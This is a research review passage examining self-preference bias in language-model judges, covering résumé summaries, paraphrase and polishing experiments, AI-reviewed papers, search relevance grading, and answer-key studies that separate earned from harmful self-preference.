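The human raters and the models also had different tasks. The raters had a link to the full résumé and judged which summary represented it more effectively. They could see when a list of part-time jobs added nothing new or left out something more important. The models had only the summaries and had to choose the candidate with the stronger résumé.

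### Polishing instead of rewriting

The follow-up test gives better evidence that missing facts don't fully explain the bias. Xu, Li and Jiang asked each model to revise the human summary for flow and wording, without adding or removing any claims. GPT-4o's bias fell from 98% to 79%, which still means it picked its own revision in about nine pairs out of ten. The bias of Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4-turbo hardly changed.

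The match is much closer here, though not perfect. One person described themselves as "Dedicated, Driven, and Dynamic", with over 20 years in customer service. GPT-4o changed the wording slightly, while Llama 3.2 1B added claims about business growth and a proven track record, despite the instructions. A good revision also makes a résumé clearer, which is a merit in itself.

The paper suggests that judges favour their own summaries because they recognise them. When the researchers instructed the judges to ignore whether a person or an AI wrote each résumé, GPT-4o's controlled bias fell from 82% to 61%, Llama 3.3 70B's from 79% to 30%, and DeepSeek-V3's from 72% to 60%. These drops fit that explanation, but the instruction was also to focus only on the quality of the content, which could make the judges discount a résumé's style without recognising who wrote it. The researchers also combined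 GPT-4o's votes with those of the two smallest Llama models, and the bias fell to 30%. This is little evidence about the cause, because adding two judges with weak preferences would dilute a correct preference just as much as a biased one.

### When models compare each other's summaries

Xu, Li and Jiang also had three of the models compare their own new summaries with each other's, to separate self-preference from a general preference for AI text. The table gives their results, converted to the share of pairs in which each judge chose the first-named text.

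| Summaries compared | DeepSeek-V3 as judge | GPT-4o as judge | Llama 3.3 70B as judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek over GPT-4o | 64% | 70% | not tested |
| DeepSeek over Llama | 84% | not tested | 53% |
| GPT-4o over Llama | not tested | 73% | 49% |

In the first row, GPT-4o preferred DeepSeek's summaries to its own, and chose them slightly more often than DeepSeek did. Both judges may have found DeepSeek's summaries better. In the other two rows, DeepSeek and GPT-4o strongly preferred their own summaries to Llama's, while Llama was almost indifferent. Self-preference could explain this, but Llama could also be less sensitive to quality or more influenced by which summary came first. Testing each judge on pairs where it wrote neither summary, which was not done, would have helped distinguish these explanations.

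With the controls, DeepSeek still favoured itself by 12% over GPT-4o and 15.5% over Llama, while GPT-4o and Llama showed no significant self-preference. There were too few human ratings to support a conclusion. Llama's estimated bias against GPT-4o based on those ratings was 13%, with a 95% interval from −22% to 47%. The earlier version reported almost the same estimate as significant, with an interval only one point wide.

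GPT-4o had chosen its own new summaries over Llama's 73% of the time, but in the polishing test it chose its own revisions over Llama's only about a quarter of the time. Llama chose its own revisions over GPT-4o's in 80% of pairs. If GPT-4o favoured its own text mainly because it recognised it, changing the writing task should not have reversed that preference. More likely, the two models' summaries differed in some way that both judges responded to. For example, Llama may have polished the human text more heavily.

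### The simulated shortlist

To estimate how these preferences could affect applicants, Xu, Li and Jiang simulated hiring in 24 occupations. In each of 30 runs per occupation, they entered five people twice each, once with the human summary and once with the judge's own, and the judge chose four of the ten entries. Averaged over GPT-4o, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 70B, the advantage of the AI summaries ranged from 23% in fields such as agriculture and automobiles to 60% in fields such as sales and accounting.

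The paper says applicants with AI summaries were 23% to 60% more likely to reach the shortlist, but these figures are again differences, the AI percentage minus the human one. If both are percentages of the shortlist, a difference of 60 points means that 80% of the shortlisted résumés had AI summaries and 20% had human ones, so an applicant with an AI summary was four times as likely to be shortlisted. With a difference of 23 points, the applicant was 1.6 times as likely.

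The simulation assumes that exactly half of the applicants use AI, that they all use the same model as the employer, and that this model writes their summaries from scratch. The judge picks from summaries alone, without a job description or a human recruiter to check its choices. In a real pool, applicants would use various models, and the judge would see their work history. The advantage also depends on how many applicants have it, and would disappear if all ten summaries came from the judge's model.

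The researchers expect an unbiased judge to split its choices equally, but this also requires the two summaries of each person to be equally informative. The AI summaries were written from the full résumé, so they may have given the judge more information. The simulation shows how a preference for AI summaries would affect a shortlist, whatever the reason for that preference.

### Does better writing help employers?

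If clearer writing helps employers find good workers, a judge is partly right to prefer it. Wiles, Munyikwa and Horton (2023), in *Algorithmic Writing Assistance on Jobseekers’ Resumes Increases Hires*, tested this with human employers on an online labour market. In June and July 2021, they randomly assigned 480,948 new job seekers to write their profiles with or without software that suggested corrections to spelling, grammar and word choice but could not generate a profile. The main analysis covers the 194,700 people who completed a profile and gained the platform's approval.

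People with the software made about 5% fewer errors per word. In their first month, 3.34% of them found work, compared with 3.09% of the others, an increase of 8% (95% interval: 3% to 13%). They didn't apply for more jobs or ask for higher pay, so the difference probably came from how employers responded to their profiles. Those who were hired earned 10% more per hour, apparently because employers chose different workers, not because anyone bargained harder.

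Wiles and colleagues compare two explanations. The clarity view is that good writing makes it easier for an employer to see what a worker can do. The signalling view is that good writing is itself evidence of ability, so software that improves it should lead employers to hire worse workers and regret it. After each job, employers privately rated the worker out of ten. The average was 8.56 for workers who had the software and 8.63 for the others, well within the margin of error. Employers were also equally likely to rehire workers from either group. Wiles and colleagues conclude that the evidence supports the clarity view.

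The ratings are weaker evidence than the hiring figures. Only about 8 in every 108 workers hired from the assisted group were hired because of the software, so even very low ratings for those 8 would barely change the average. The two averages imply a rating of about 7.6 for these extra workers, a full point below the rest. But that estimate is uncertain by more than two points either way, so they could have been as good as the others or much worse.

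The experiment makes it plausible that part of a judge's preference for AI summaries reflects a real improvement, but it doesn't show that all of it does. If one assisted and one unassisted worker had competed for the same job, an 8% advantage would mean the assisted worker won roughly 52% of the time, whereas GPT-4o chose its own polished summaries about 90% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because light corrections change a text much less than a model's revision does, and employers also saw other information, such as the pay each applicant asked for. Still, nothing in the employers' behaviour suggests that better wording alone justifies a 90% preference.

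Wiles and colleagues also leave open the possibility that the signalling view holds for jobs that involve a lot of writing. For those jobs, a summary written by the applicant would be a small sample of their work. A summary written by a model would not show how well the applicant writes, so a judge that preferred it would be choosing the less informative text.

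## Rewriting the text: what paraphrase experiments isolate

The polishing test with résumés used a content-preserving rewrite, which changes the wording of a text but not its substance. If the judge's verdict changes, the cause may be the new style or a difference in quality.

Researchers use rewrites in three ways.

| Swap | What the experimenter does | What a changed verdict could mean |
|---|---|---|
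| Polishing | Has a model reword a human text | The judge rewards AI style, or the text got better |
| Disguising | Rewords the judge's own text | The judge favoured its own wording, or the text got worse |
| Restyling | Makes an AI text read as human | The judge rewards AI style, or the text got worse |

Polishing and restyling test for a general preference for AI text, and disguising tests for self-preference.

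### The recognition hypothesis

The idea behind disguising text is that models favour their own writing because they recognise it. Panickssery and colleagues tested this by changing how well models recognise their own writing. They had GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles, then fine-tuned each model (gave it extra training) to pick out its own summary from a pair. After training on 500 articles, both models were over 90% accurate. The better a model was at recognising its own summaries, the more strongly it preferred them, and the relationship was roughly linear.

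Panickssery and colleagues found no sign that fine-tuning had improved the models' summaries, which is some evidence against the possibility that models recognise their own summaries because they are better. They also trained models on unrelated tasks, such as picking the longer summary or the one with more vowels, and these models showed the same linear relationship between self-recognition and self-preference.

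The unrelated tasks don't establish whether recognition causes preference, because every question shows an article and two summaries and asks for a "1" or a "2". A model trained to pick its own summary may keep picking it when the question changes to quality. A model trained to pick the longer summary may do so whether the question is about authorship or quality. Recognition and preference would then rise and fall together, even if neither caused the other.

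Panickssery and colleagues say that their experiments support the hypothesis without fully confirming it. They proposed testing it more directly by paraphrasing a model's text so that the model no longer recognises it, then checking whether the preference goes away.

### Replacing two words

Mahbub and Feng (2026) ran a test of this kind in *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about stories and magazine articles that average about 4,200 words. Each model chose one of four options and gave a reason. A judge then read the passage, the question and two models' answers, and said which answer was correct. Mahbub and Feng kept only pairs with one right and one wrong answer. They ran each pair in both orders and dropped verdicts that changed with the order.

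They were most interested in pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong, since choosing it would be a mistake. They call this harmful self-preference. To disguise the judge's answer, they had another model, Llama 3.3 70B, replace two words with synonyms. The table shows the results for four of the nine judges.

| Judge | Accuracy when its own answer is wrong, before | After | Recognition of its own answers, before | After |
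|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Small-24B | 26.8% | 33.5% | 8.3% | 7.1% |
| Kimi-K2 | 28.8% | 32.2% | 67.0% | 65.9% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 28.3% | 31.4% | 76.2% | 72.9% |
| GLM-4.5-Air | 60.6% | 63.9% | 46.2% | 42.8% |

All four judges became more accurate, but most of the preference remained. Mistral-Small chose its own wrong answer about 66% of the time, down from 73%.

The recognition figures fit the hypothesis only loosely. Mistral-Small gained the most accuracy, although it already almost never recognised its own answers and its recognition fell by only about one point. The comparison is rough because the recognition figures seem to cover all pairs, not just those where the judge was wrong.

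The gain in accuracy might also have nothing to do with authorship. If replacing two words makes an answer slightly worse, any judge should choose it less often. This looks like better judgment when the edited answer is the wrong one, but it makes the judge less accurate when the edited answer is the right one. Across both kinds of pair, the swap raised accuracy for six of the nine judges but lowered it by 2.8% for DeepSeek-V3 and 0.3% for Mistral-Small. Mistral-Small must therefore have become less accurate on pairs where its own answer was right.

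This is why Mahbub and Feng also measured how third-party judges, which had written neither answer, reacted to the same edits. Suppose an edit makes an answer's author choose it 7 points less often and other judges choose it 2 points less often. The 2-point drop is an estimate of how much the edit harmed the answer for everyone, and the other 5 points depend on who is judging. Mahbub and Feng found that every judge reacted significantly more to edits of its own answers than to those of other models' answers. They also had 30 freelance raters compare 500 answers with their edited versions, without telling them which was which, and the raters showed no detectable preference.

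So damage to the answers is unlikely to be the main explanation, but recognition may not be either. A model tends to write words it finds probable, and it will often find a synonym chosen by another model less probable. The judge may like the edited answer less because the wording is less familiar, without identifying its author. Third-party judges would react less to the edits, because the original wording was not especially familiar to them.

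Mahbub and Feng ran a similar test on computer code, where it is easier to check that a rewrite preserves the substance. An outside model changed the style of Python programs, and the researchers discarded the 2% whose output changed. When Llama 3.3 70B judged pairs in which its own program was wrong, the rewriting raised its accuracy against five of six competitors. Against GPT-3.5, accuracy rose from 23% to 55%, while the judge's recognition of its own code stayed at about 14%. The sample is small (the accuracy figures match 5 and 12 correct verdicts out of 22), but there is no sign that the judge improved because it stopped recognising its own code.

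### Removing the difference in style

Disguising two words can reduce self-preference, but removing the whole difference in style had the opposite effect. Mahbub and Feng had the judge paraphrase the competitor's answer, so that both answers were in the judge's own style. Judges became better at identifying their own answers and more likely to prefer them when those answers were wrong.

Mahbub and Feng's explanation is that a judge also favours answers it agrees with. A model that chose option B when answering the question will probably still judge B correct, and no paraphrase can change that without changing the answer. Agreement could also be mistaken for recognition, since a model that has to guess which answer it wrote can pick the one it agrees with. Among pairs where the judge's own answer was wrong, recognition and preference correlated at 0.63, and agreement could have produced some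 of that correlation.

A judge that believes B is correct might choose B just as often when another model wrote it, which would be agreement rather than favouring itself. A later reanalysis of both studies examines this possibility. A model that believes B also had to restate the competitor's case for another option, and may have weakened it. Third-party judges could check for this, as they did with the synonyms.

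To compare the effect of style with that of agreement, Mahbub and Feng had each judge write a reason for the competitor's correct option and had the competitor write one for the judge's wrong option. The three stronger judges became more likely to choose the correct option, even though it contradicted their earlier answer, while the two weaker judges became less likely to choose it. Mahbub and Feng conclude that stronger models prefer their own writing more strongly. But stronger models may also write better reasons, so they may have chosen the correct option more often partly because it now had the better argument.

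### Polishing human papers

*LLM-REVal* covers the other main use of rewriting, which is polishing human text with AI. The researchers took 100 human papers submitted to ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and had DeepSeek models write papers from the same keywords. The reviewing model, DeepSeek-R1, gave the AI papers an average of 6.21 out of ten and the human papers 5.94. In comparisons between papers with the same keywords, the AI paper scored higher 66% of the time and the human paper 26%.

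These figures alone are weak evidence about style, because papers that share keywords can differ in everything else. The AI papers also reported made-up results. The researchers had the model predict them because running real experiments would have taken too long. A reviewer that couldn't detect this might have been rewarding impressive findings rather than style.

Human annotators clearly disagreed with the model's preference. The researchers took the 15 pairs with the largest score gaps in favour of AI and gave each to two annotators, who did not know who wrote the papers. The annotators chose the human paper in 17 of 30 judgments (57%) and the AI paper in 10 (33%), with three ties. If annotators had no preference, a split at least this uneven would still happen about a quarter of the time, so the sample is too small to show that people prefer the human papers.

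The polishing test is better evidence about wording. A model reworded human papers paragraph by paragraph, in steps from 20% to 100% of the text. The rewording was meant to leave the content unchanged. With 40% of the text reworded, the average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94, a gain almost as large as the original gap between AI and human papers. The polished papers also became more like AI papers in length and vocabulary, as we would expect if the reviewer was responding to AI style.

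Some of the gain may be an artefact of how the papers were selected. They started at an average of 5.69, below the 5.94 average for all 100 human papers. If the researchers chose them for their low scores, some had probably scored low by chance, and a second review would have raised the average even without polishing. Reviewing the unpolished papers again would show how much of the gain came from this.

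In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) had Claude Opus 5 rewrite 504 ICLR papers twice, once in a confident style and once in a cautious one. They compared the two rewrites with each other instead of with the original. Since the same model wrote both versions, AI authorship can't explain a difference between their scores. Six reviewing models, including GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, read one version at a time and consistently favoured the confident one. Scores differed much less between rewrites that imitated native and non-native academic English, and the effect varied between models.

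Macharla Vasu and colleagues conclude that the model reviewers reward confident rhetoric, but the models may instead be penalising caution. The original papers had 1.5 hedging expressions per 1,000 words, the confident versions 0.8 and the cautious versions 13.6, so the cautious versions were much further from normal academic writing. Hedges can also change what a paper claims, because "these results suggest" is weaker than "these results show". The experiment shows that wording can change a model's review, but confident wording differs from AI wording.

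### Why rewritten search results gained nothing

In *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants*, Balog, Metzler and Qin (2025) found no preference for AI rewrites. They used 4,000 query-passage pairs, 1,000 at each of four relevance levels that human assessors had assigned. Gemini 1.5 Flash rewrote every passage, and Gemini 1.5 Pro graded the relevance of both versions. The rewrites received no more high grades than the originals, and slightly more low ones.

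Balog and colleagues also tested whole rankings. They took lists of passages sorted from most to least relevant by human grades, replaced each passage with its rewrite, and had the same judge grade the passages again. From these grades they calculated NDCG@10, a score from 0 to 1 that is higher when the most relevant passages come first. The two versions scored 0.868 and 0.883 on one set of queries, and 0.825 and 0.818 on another. Neither difference was significant.

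The most likely reason for the contrast with *LLM-REVal* is that the tasks differ. A relevance judge has to decide whether a passage answers a query, and better prose won't make an off-topic passage relevant. A reviewer is supposed to consider how clearly a paper presents its ideas, so better writing can legitimately affect the score.

The experiments also differed in how small an effect they could detect. The judge in Balog and colleagues' experiment had only four grades, and a slight preference for a passage's wording may not raise its grade. In *LLM-REVal*, each paper's score was the average of seven ratings on a ten-point scale, so smaller shifts could show up. The instructions probably mattered too, because Balog and colleagues asked only for a rewrite, which is less likely to make a model improve the text than a request to polish it.

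A loss of relevance may also have hidden a preference for the rewrites' style, if the rewrites dropped details that helped to answer the queries. Balog and colleagues assumed that relevance had not changed, because human assessors in an earlier study had found no change in rewrites made with the same prompt.

On the other hand, the rewriter and the judge were both Gemini models, so any preference for text from the same model family should have raised the rewrites' grades. The grades did not rise, which is more informative than the same result would be with unrelated models. Still, the study tested only one pair of models on one task, and Balog and colleagues call it preliminary.

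The result also doesn't apply to every part of a search engine. Earlier studies found that neural retrievers, the models that find and order passages, often rank AI-written passages above human-written ones with similar meanings. According to *Relevance Supervision Can Teach Neural Retrievers to Prefer LLM-Generated Text* (2026), training on relevance labels can create this preference. A judge that works from a prompt may not have had that training.

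### When the rewrite is simply better

The main objection to polishing experiments is that polish can improve a text. Miletić and Falk (2026), in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?*, provide some evidence that human readers also like the polished versions. They had GPT-3.5 improve passages from language technology papers, using prompts that researchers commonly use for their own writing. Twenty experts then compared 200 of the originals with their polished versions.

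On a scale from −2 to 2, where zero means no preference, the experts leaned toward the AI version by 0.44 on clarity, 0.25 on excitement, 0.12 on authenticity and 0.08 on trustworthiness. The trustworthiness result was not quite statistically significant. The experts' preference was strongest for clarity, which many of the prompts had asked the model to improve.

The experts' dislike of AI does not seem to have lowered these ratings much. The five whom Miletić and Falk interviewed afterwards were generally negative about AI writing. Most had guessed which version was written by AI, but they weren't sure.

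This makes it plausible that some of the 0.25-point gain in *LLM-REVal* reflects clearer writing, but not that all of it does, because the experts' preferences were modest and they often preferred the original. The experts also didn't judge whether the passages were better science. Miletić and Falk note that models asked to improve a text often remove its references. This changes the content, and readers may prefer the rewrite partly because a paragraph without citations can be easier to read, even though a researcher would find its claims harder to check. Miletić and Falk also selected the 200 pairs by hand and left out noisy ones, so a typical rewrite might have done worse.

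Measuring how much of a judge's score increase is justified requires blind human scores for the same polished papers. If polishing raised human scores by 0.05 and the judge's by 0.25, clarity would be a poor explanation for most of the judge's increase.

### Making AI text read as human

Restyling AI text is the least developed of the three swaps. *Please Make it Sound like Human* (2026), which trains models to do it, describes it as much less studied than detecting AI text. In *Small Is Enough* (2026), language models rated from 0 to 10 how AI-written various paragraphs seemed, and some of these paragraphs were AI text restyled to sound like a particular person. Such ratings can show whether the restyling hides the AI author, but finding out whether it makes a judge like the text less would require comparing the restyled text with the AI original.

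Polishing can make a text both clearer and more AI-like, and clumsy restyling can do the reverse. In either case, an experimenter who ignores quality will overestimate the effect of style. A skilled human editor could separate the two by making an AI text clearer but less typical of AI. If judges still preferred the unedited version, clarity could not be the reason.

### Checking a rewrite

Paraphrase experiments first need to check that the rewriting preserved the meaning. A common method is to compare embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent a text's meaning. Chen and colleagues did this for restyled answers from Llama 3.1 70B and found that the embeddings before and after restyling largely overlapped. In the study by Macharla Vasu and colleagues, all four kinds of rewrite scored at least 0.997 out of 1 for similarity to the original. But embeddings can miss small changes that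 matter, such as a dropped "not" or a different number. AlignScore, a measure of factual consistency, separated the rewrites more clearly. The cautious versions scored 0.895, and the other three kinds scored between 0.96 and 0.98. When the researchers ignored hedges and similar expressions, the score for the cautious versions rose to 0.935, so much of the shortfall came from the hedging.

Researchers should check length separately, because many judges favour longer answers and a longer rewrite may contain new material. Macharla Vasu and colleagues told their rewriting model to preserve each paper's length and structure. In *LLM-REVal*, polishing moved the papers' length toward that of AI papers, so the effect of wording is mixed with that of length.

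Blind human ratings can show whether quality has changed, but finding no significant difference isn't enough, since a small study can easily miss one. An equivalence test instead checks whether the difference is smaller than a set margin. For example, *Inside the Unfair Judge* (2026) added markers to answers, such as appeals to popularity or authority, and left the body of each answer unchanged. Human ratings of quality moved by less than 0.30 points in either direction, whereas the judge's score fell by 1.56 points for one type of marker and by 0.57 to 0.94 for three others. Any drop in quality that people saw was too small to explain the judge's lower scores.

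Finally, the judge should not produce the rewrite, and preferably neither should a model from the same family. Otherwise a preference for the new version could be self-preference or family preference. Mahbub and Feng used an outside model for their synonyms, but it was a Llama model, as were three of their five main judges. A stricter design would have the same unrelated model rewrite both texts in a human-versus-AI pair. Both would then have similar wording, and if the rewrites passed the other checks, any remaining preference would probably come from the content.

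## Tasks with correct answers: earned and unearned self-preference

An answer key avoids the main doubt about paraphrase experiments, which is whether the rewrite changed the text's quality. A judge that prefers its own solution to a maths problem is mistaken if that solution is wrong, however well it reads, but is showing good judgment if it is the only correct one. Mahbub and Feng concentrated on the mistakes. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) used answer keys in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* to measure how much self-preference is mistaken and how much is earned.

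### How the experiment worked

The judges were 11 models from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. Each judge answered a set of questions and then compared its answers with those of the same seven models, which ranged from the small Llama 3.2 1B to GPT-4o. The seven were the same for every judge because a judge compared only with weak models would more often be right to prefer its own answers.

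The questions came from three standard tests. MATH500 has 500 maths problems, and a solution counts as correct if its final answer matches the key. MMLU has multiple-choice questions on factual knowledge, and Chen and colleagues used a random 1,000 of them. MBPP+ has short Python programming tasks, and the researchers checked each program by running it on test cases.

The judge saw the question and both answers without the authors' names. It replied with a single label for the first answer, the second answer or a tie, and could not reason before answering. It judged each pair in both orders. If it called a tie in one order and picked an answer in the other, that pick was the result. If it picked different answers in the two orders, the result was a tie.

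### Three measures of self-preference

The self-preference ratio is the share of all pairs in which the judge chooses its own answer:

self-preference ratio = P(chooses own answer).

This ratio mixes good and bad verdicts, so the other two measures use only pairs with exactly one correct answer. When both answers are correct, the judge may choose the clearer one or the one whose style it favors, and neither choice is an error. When both are wrong, neither choice is correct.

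Within the pairs that remain, the legitimate self-preference ratio starts from the judge's choices. It is the share of the judge's votes for itself that were right:

legitimate ratio = P(own answer is correct | chooses own answer).

The harmful self-preference propensity starts from the judge's errors. It is how often the judge chooses its own wrong answer when the rival's is right:

harmful propensity = P(chooses own answer | only the rival's answer is correct).

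Chen and colleagues calculate each measure for each rival and then take the unweighted average over the seven. They also report judge accuracy, which is how often the judge picks the correct answer when only one of the two is correct.

An invented judge that compares 100 of its answers with a weaker rival's shows how far the measures can diverge.

| Which answer is correct | Pairs | Judge chooses its own | Judge chooses the rival's | Tie |
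|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the judge's | 60 | 57 | 1 | 2 |
| Only the rival's | 10 | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Both | 20 | 6 | 4 | 10 |
| Neither | 10 | 3 | 2 | 5 |
| Total | 100 | 75 | 8 | 17 |

The self-preference ratio is 75 out of 100, or 75%. In the 70 pairs with one correct answer, the judge chose its own answer 66 times, and that answer was correct 57 times, so the legitimate ratio is 57/66, or 86%. In the 10 pairs where only the rival was correct, the judge still chose its own answer 9 times, so the harmful propensity is 90%. The judge is usually right when it prefers itself because it usually answers the questions correctly.

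### What the judges did

Models that answered more questions correctly were also more accurate judges. The correlation between the two, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship, was 0.795 on MATH500, 0.708 on MMLU and 0.899 on MBPP+. These models also chose their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.801, 0.817 and 0.771 respectively on the same benchmarks. All these estimates are rough because they come from only eleven models. For the MMLU correlation between answering and judging, the usual formula gives a 95% interval of about 0.19 to 0.92, and the true uncertainty is larger because several of the models are closely related.

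The table shows six of the judges. "Own" is the self-preference ratio, "legitimate" is the legitimate ratio and "harmful" is the harmful propensity.

| Judge | MATH500: own | Legitimate | Harmful | MMLU: own | Legitimate | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 72B | 55% | 97% | 86% | 53% | 84% | 74% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 51% | 98% | 71% | 62% | 80% | 76% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 97% | 34% | 58% | 89% | 73% |
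| Gemma 2 27B | 27% | 81% | 64% | 19% | 69% | 47% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12% | 76% | 30% | 23% | 61% | 48% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8% | 52% | 33% | 5% | 33% | 30% |

Chen and colleagues conclude that strong models' self-preference is mostly justified, but that when strong models are wrong, they tend to prefer their own answers more than weak models do. On MATH500, the largest models' legitimate ratios are above 95%, except for Llama 3.1 70B's, which is 90.5%. The second conclusion holds less consistently. Llama 3.3 70B is one of the strongest judges on MATH500, but its harmful propensity is close to that of the smallest Llama. On MBPP+ the relationship is weak, and Llama 3.1 8B prefers its own wrong programs slightly more often than Qwen2.5 72B does (65% against 63%).

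### Does a high legitimate ratio mean good judging?

The legitimate ratio can be high even if correctness has no effect on the judge's choices. Suppose the invented judge had picked its own answer in every pair without reading either one. It would have been right in 60 of the 70 pairs with one correct answer, so its legitimate ratio would still be 86%. Its judge accuracy would also be 86%, slightly above the 83% it achieved by reading the answers. Correctness had little effect on its actual choices, since it picked its own answer in 95% of the pairs where that answer was right and in 90% of those where it was wrong.

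The same arithmetic produces some of the reported correlation between answering well and judging well. If all 11 judges always chose their own answers, the ones that answered more questions correctly would still be the more accurate judges. The correlation therefore can't show by itself that skill at maths makes a model better at recognising a correct proof.

Judging is harder against a rival of similar strength, because a judge can no longer do well just by choosing its own answers. Qwen2.5 72B's judge accuracy, averaged over all seven rivals, was 92% on MATH500, 78% on MMLU and 77% on MBPP+. Against GPT-4o alone, it fell to 76%, 60% and 42%. Its legitimate ratio against GPT-4o was 87% on MATH500 but only 45% on MMLU and 40% on MBPP+, so most of its votes for itself on those last two benchmarks were wrong.

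When a strong model prefers its own answer, that answer is usually correct, at least when the competing answer comes from a weaker model. This is useful to anyone relying on the verdicts, but it doesn't establish that the judge preferred the answer because it was correct, which someone trying to separate quality from authorship needs to know.

### How firm is the 86%?

The harmful propensity avoids this problem because a judge can't score well on it by choosing its own answers. But it is measured on a model's errors, and strong models make few. When Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, they had only 20 wrong answers from Qwen2.5 72B on MATH500 and 50 on MMLU. With 20 independent cases, an observed rate of 86% is consistent with a true rate between about 65% and 95%. The researchers also attribute much of the harmful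 self-preference to the difficulty of the questions.

Qwen2.5 72B's average harmful propensity on MATH500 is 86%, but it would probably be well below that if every pair counted equally. The average gives each rival equal weight, although weak rivals seldom solve a problem that Qwen gets wrong and so contribute few pairs. The rate is 100% against five rivals, 53.3% against GPT-4o and 50% against Mistral Small. A rate of 100% can come from a single pair, while 53.3% requires at least 15.

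Under the definitions above, two of the published figures also contradict each other. Against Phi-3.5 on MATH500, Qwen2.5 72B has a legitimate ratio of 100%, meaning it never chose its own answer when only the rival's was right. Its harmful propensity against the same rival is also 100%, meaning it always did. Most likely, the harmful figures count some ties as votes for the judge's own answer. If so, part of the 86% consists of cases where Qwen rated the two answers equal or changed its choice when their order changed. Those cases are still errors, but they are weaker evidence of favouritism than choosing the worse answer.

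The MMLU figure of 73.5% is based on more errors, but it varies even more with the rival model, from 21% against GPT-4o to 100% against Llama 3.2 1B. Lucky guesses could be one reason. A one-billion-parameter model that guesses among four options will be right about a quarter of the time, perhaps with a poor explanation. If the judge prefers its own wrong but better-argued answer, it is mistaken according to the answer key, but its choice is not unreasonable given what it read.

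### Reasoning before the verdict

In the main experiment, the judge had to give its verdict at once. Chen and colleagues also let the judge reason first, in two ways. In the shorter version, the same model wrote a chain of reasoning, usually of one to a few hundred tokens (words or pieces of words). In the longer version, the judges were Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek had further trained to reason at length, and they often wrote more than a thousand tokens on the coding task. The table shows the harmful propensity for two of the five pairs of models.

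| Judge and task | No reasoning | Short reasoning | Long reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 32B, MATH500 | 71.0% | 56.2% | 34.6% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MMLU | 76.0% | 57.1% | 55.9% |
| Qwen2.5 32B, MBPP+ | 50.2% | 30.1% | 5.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MATH500 | 34.3% | 21.2% | 17.6% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MMLU | 73.4% | 68.5% | 61.9% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, MBPP+ | 44.1% | 34.8% | 8.6% |

The harmful propensity fell at each step for all five pairs of models on all three tasks. It fell least on MMLU, perhaps because thinking for longer can help a model find a slip in a calculation but can't help it correct a fact it remembers wrongly.

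The comparison between no reasoning and short reasoning is cleaner because the judge and its answers stay the same. The long-reasoning judges were different models evaluating their own, different answers, and those answers' errors may have been easier to spot. Even the cleaner comparison doesn't show that reasoning makes a judge less partial, because a judge that works through the problem may find the right answer this time and vote for whichever text contains it. The benefit may also be unreliable, since Roytburg and colleagues got inconsistent results when they re-tested it with a stricter comparison.

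### Which model should be the judge?

Stronger models judge more accurately overall, but they more often prefer their own answer when it is wrong. A stronger model can still be the better judge because it gives fewer wrong answers. Suppose a weak judge compares its own answers with a rival's in 100 pairs, and in 20 of them its answer is wrong and the rival's is right. If it prefers its own answer in 40% of those 20 pairs, it gives 8 bad verdicts. A strong judge that is wrong in only 5 such pairs and prefers its own answer in 85% of them gives about 4.

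For someone who wants a model to check its own work, the cases that matter are those where the model's draft is wrong. If the strong judge in this example compared its wrong draft with an alternative and kept the answer it preferred, it would keep its error 85% of the time.

Chen and colleagues recommend testing a model on a task before using it to judge that task, sending each question to the model that is best in the subject, and reserving human review for the kinds of question on which the judge tends to fail. This advice is sensible when answer keys exist for similar questions, because without them it is hard to find out which model is best or where the judge fails.

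### What an answer key leaves out

An answer key is the firmest quality standard in this debate, but correctness is only one part of quality. The key gives the same credit to a clear solution and a nearly unreadable one if both are correct. It also doesn't penalize a program that passes every test but is hard to maintain, or a solution that reaches the right number through bad reasoning. The two main measures leave out pairs where both answers are correct, although a model's pure preference for its own style would be easiest to see in those pairs.

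The instructions to the judges didn't fully match the key. For MBPP+, judges were asked which program was more accurate. For MATH500 and MMLU, they were asked which answer was better in quality, and weren't told that only the final answer would count. A judge that gave some credit for a good explanation was therefore following its instructions, though most people would agree that a wrong answer to a maths problem is a worse one.

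Errors in the answer key can also make strong models seem to defend wrong answers more often than they do. Suppose the key is wrong on 2 of 100 questions, and a weak model and a strong model both answer those 2 correctly. If the weak model makes 38 real errors, 40 of its answers are marked wrong, and one in 20 of those is actually correct. If the strong model makes 4 real errors, 6 of its answers are marked wrong, and a third of those are correct. If the strong model defends these correct answers, its harmful propensity rises even though it judged correctly. Such cases are counted only if the rival gives the same wrong answer as the key, so the effect may be small, but it grows as models improve.

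The 11 judges in the main experiment all date from 2024. Newer models make fewer errors on tests like these, so a repeat would need harder questions to produce enough cases for measuring how they treat their own errors.

The experiment also contains no human-written answers, so it tests only whether models favour themselves over other models. To test whether they favour AI text over human text, an experimenter could use an answer key to pair correct human solutions with incorrect AI ones, and correct AI solutions with incorrect human ones. A judge that chose only on correctness would pick the right solution equally often in both kinds of pair, provided the errors were equally hard to spot. If it picked many more wrong AI solutions than wrong human ones, correctness couldn't explain the preference.

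### From maths problems to essays

Most disputed judgments, such as those about job applications, essays and papers under review, have no correct answer to check against. Chen and colleagues give two reasons to expect their results to carry over to these cases. The first is that the likely causes of self-preference lie in the model. It may favour text that resembles its own because it finds such text more probable, or because its training rewarded that way of writing, and either tendency should be present whether it is grading algebra or an essay. The second is that subjective tasks often have checkable parts. A persuasive essay contains factual claims and inferences, and a judge that can't recognise its own factual errors on MMLU will probably miss them in an essay.

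The second argument is convincing about factual errors. A model that wrongly believes a treaty dates from 1850 may write that date in its own essay and then approve it as the judge. But the argument is little help in predicting how the judge will weigh tone, structure or originality, which often decide between two competent essays.

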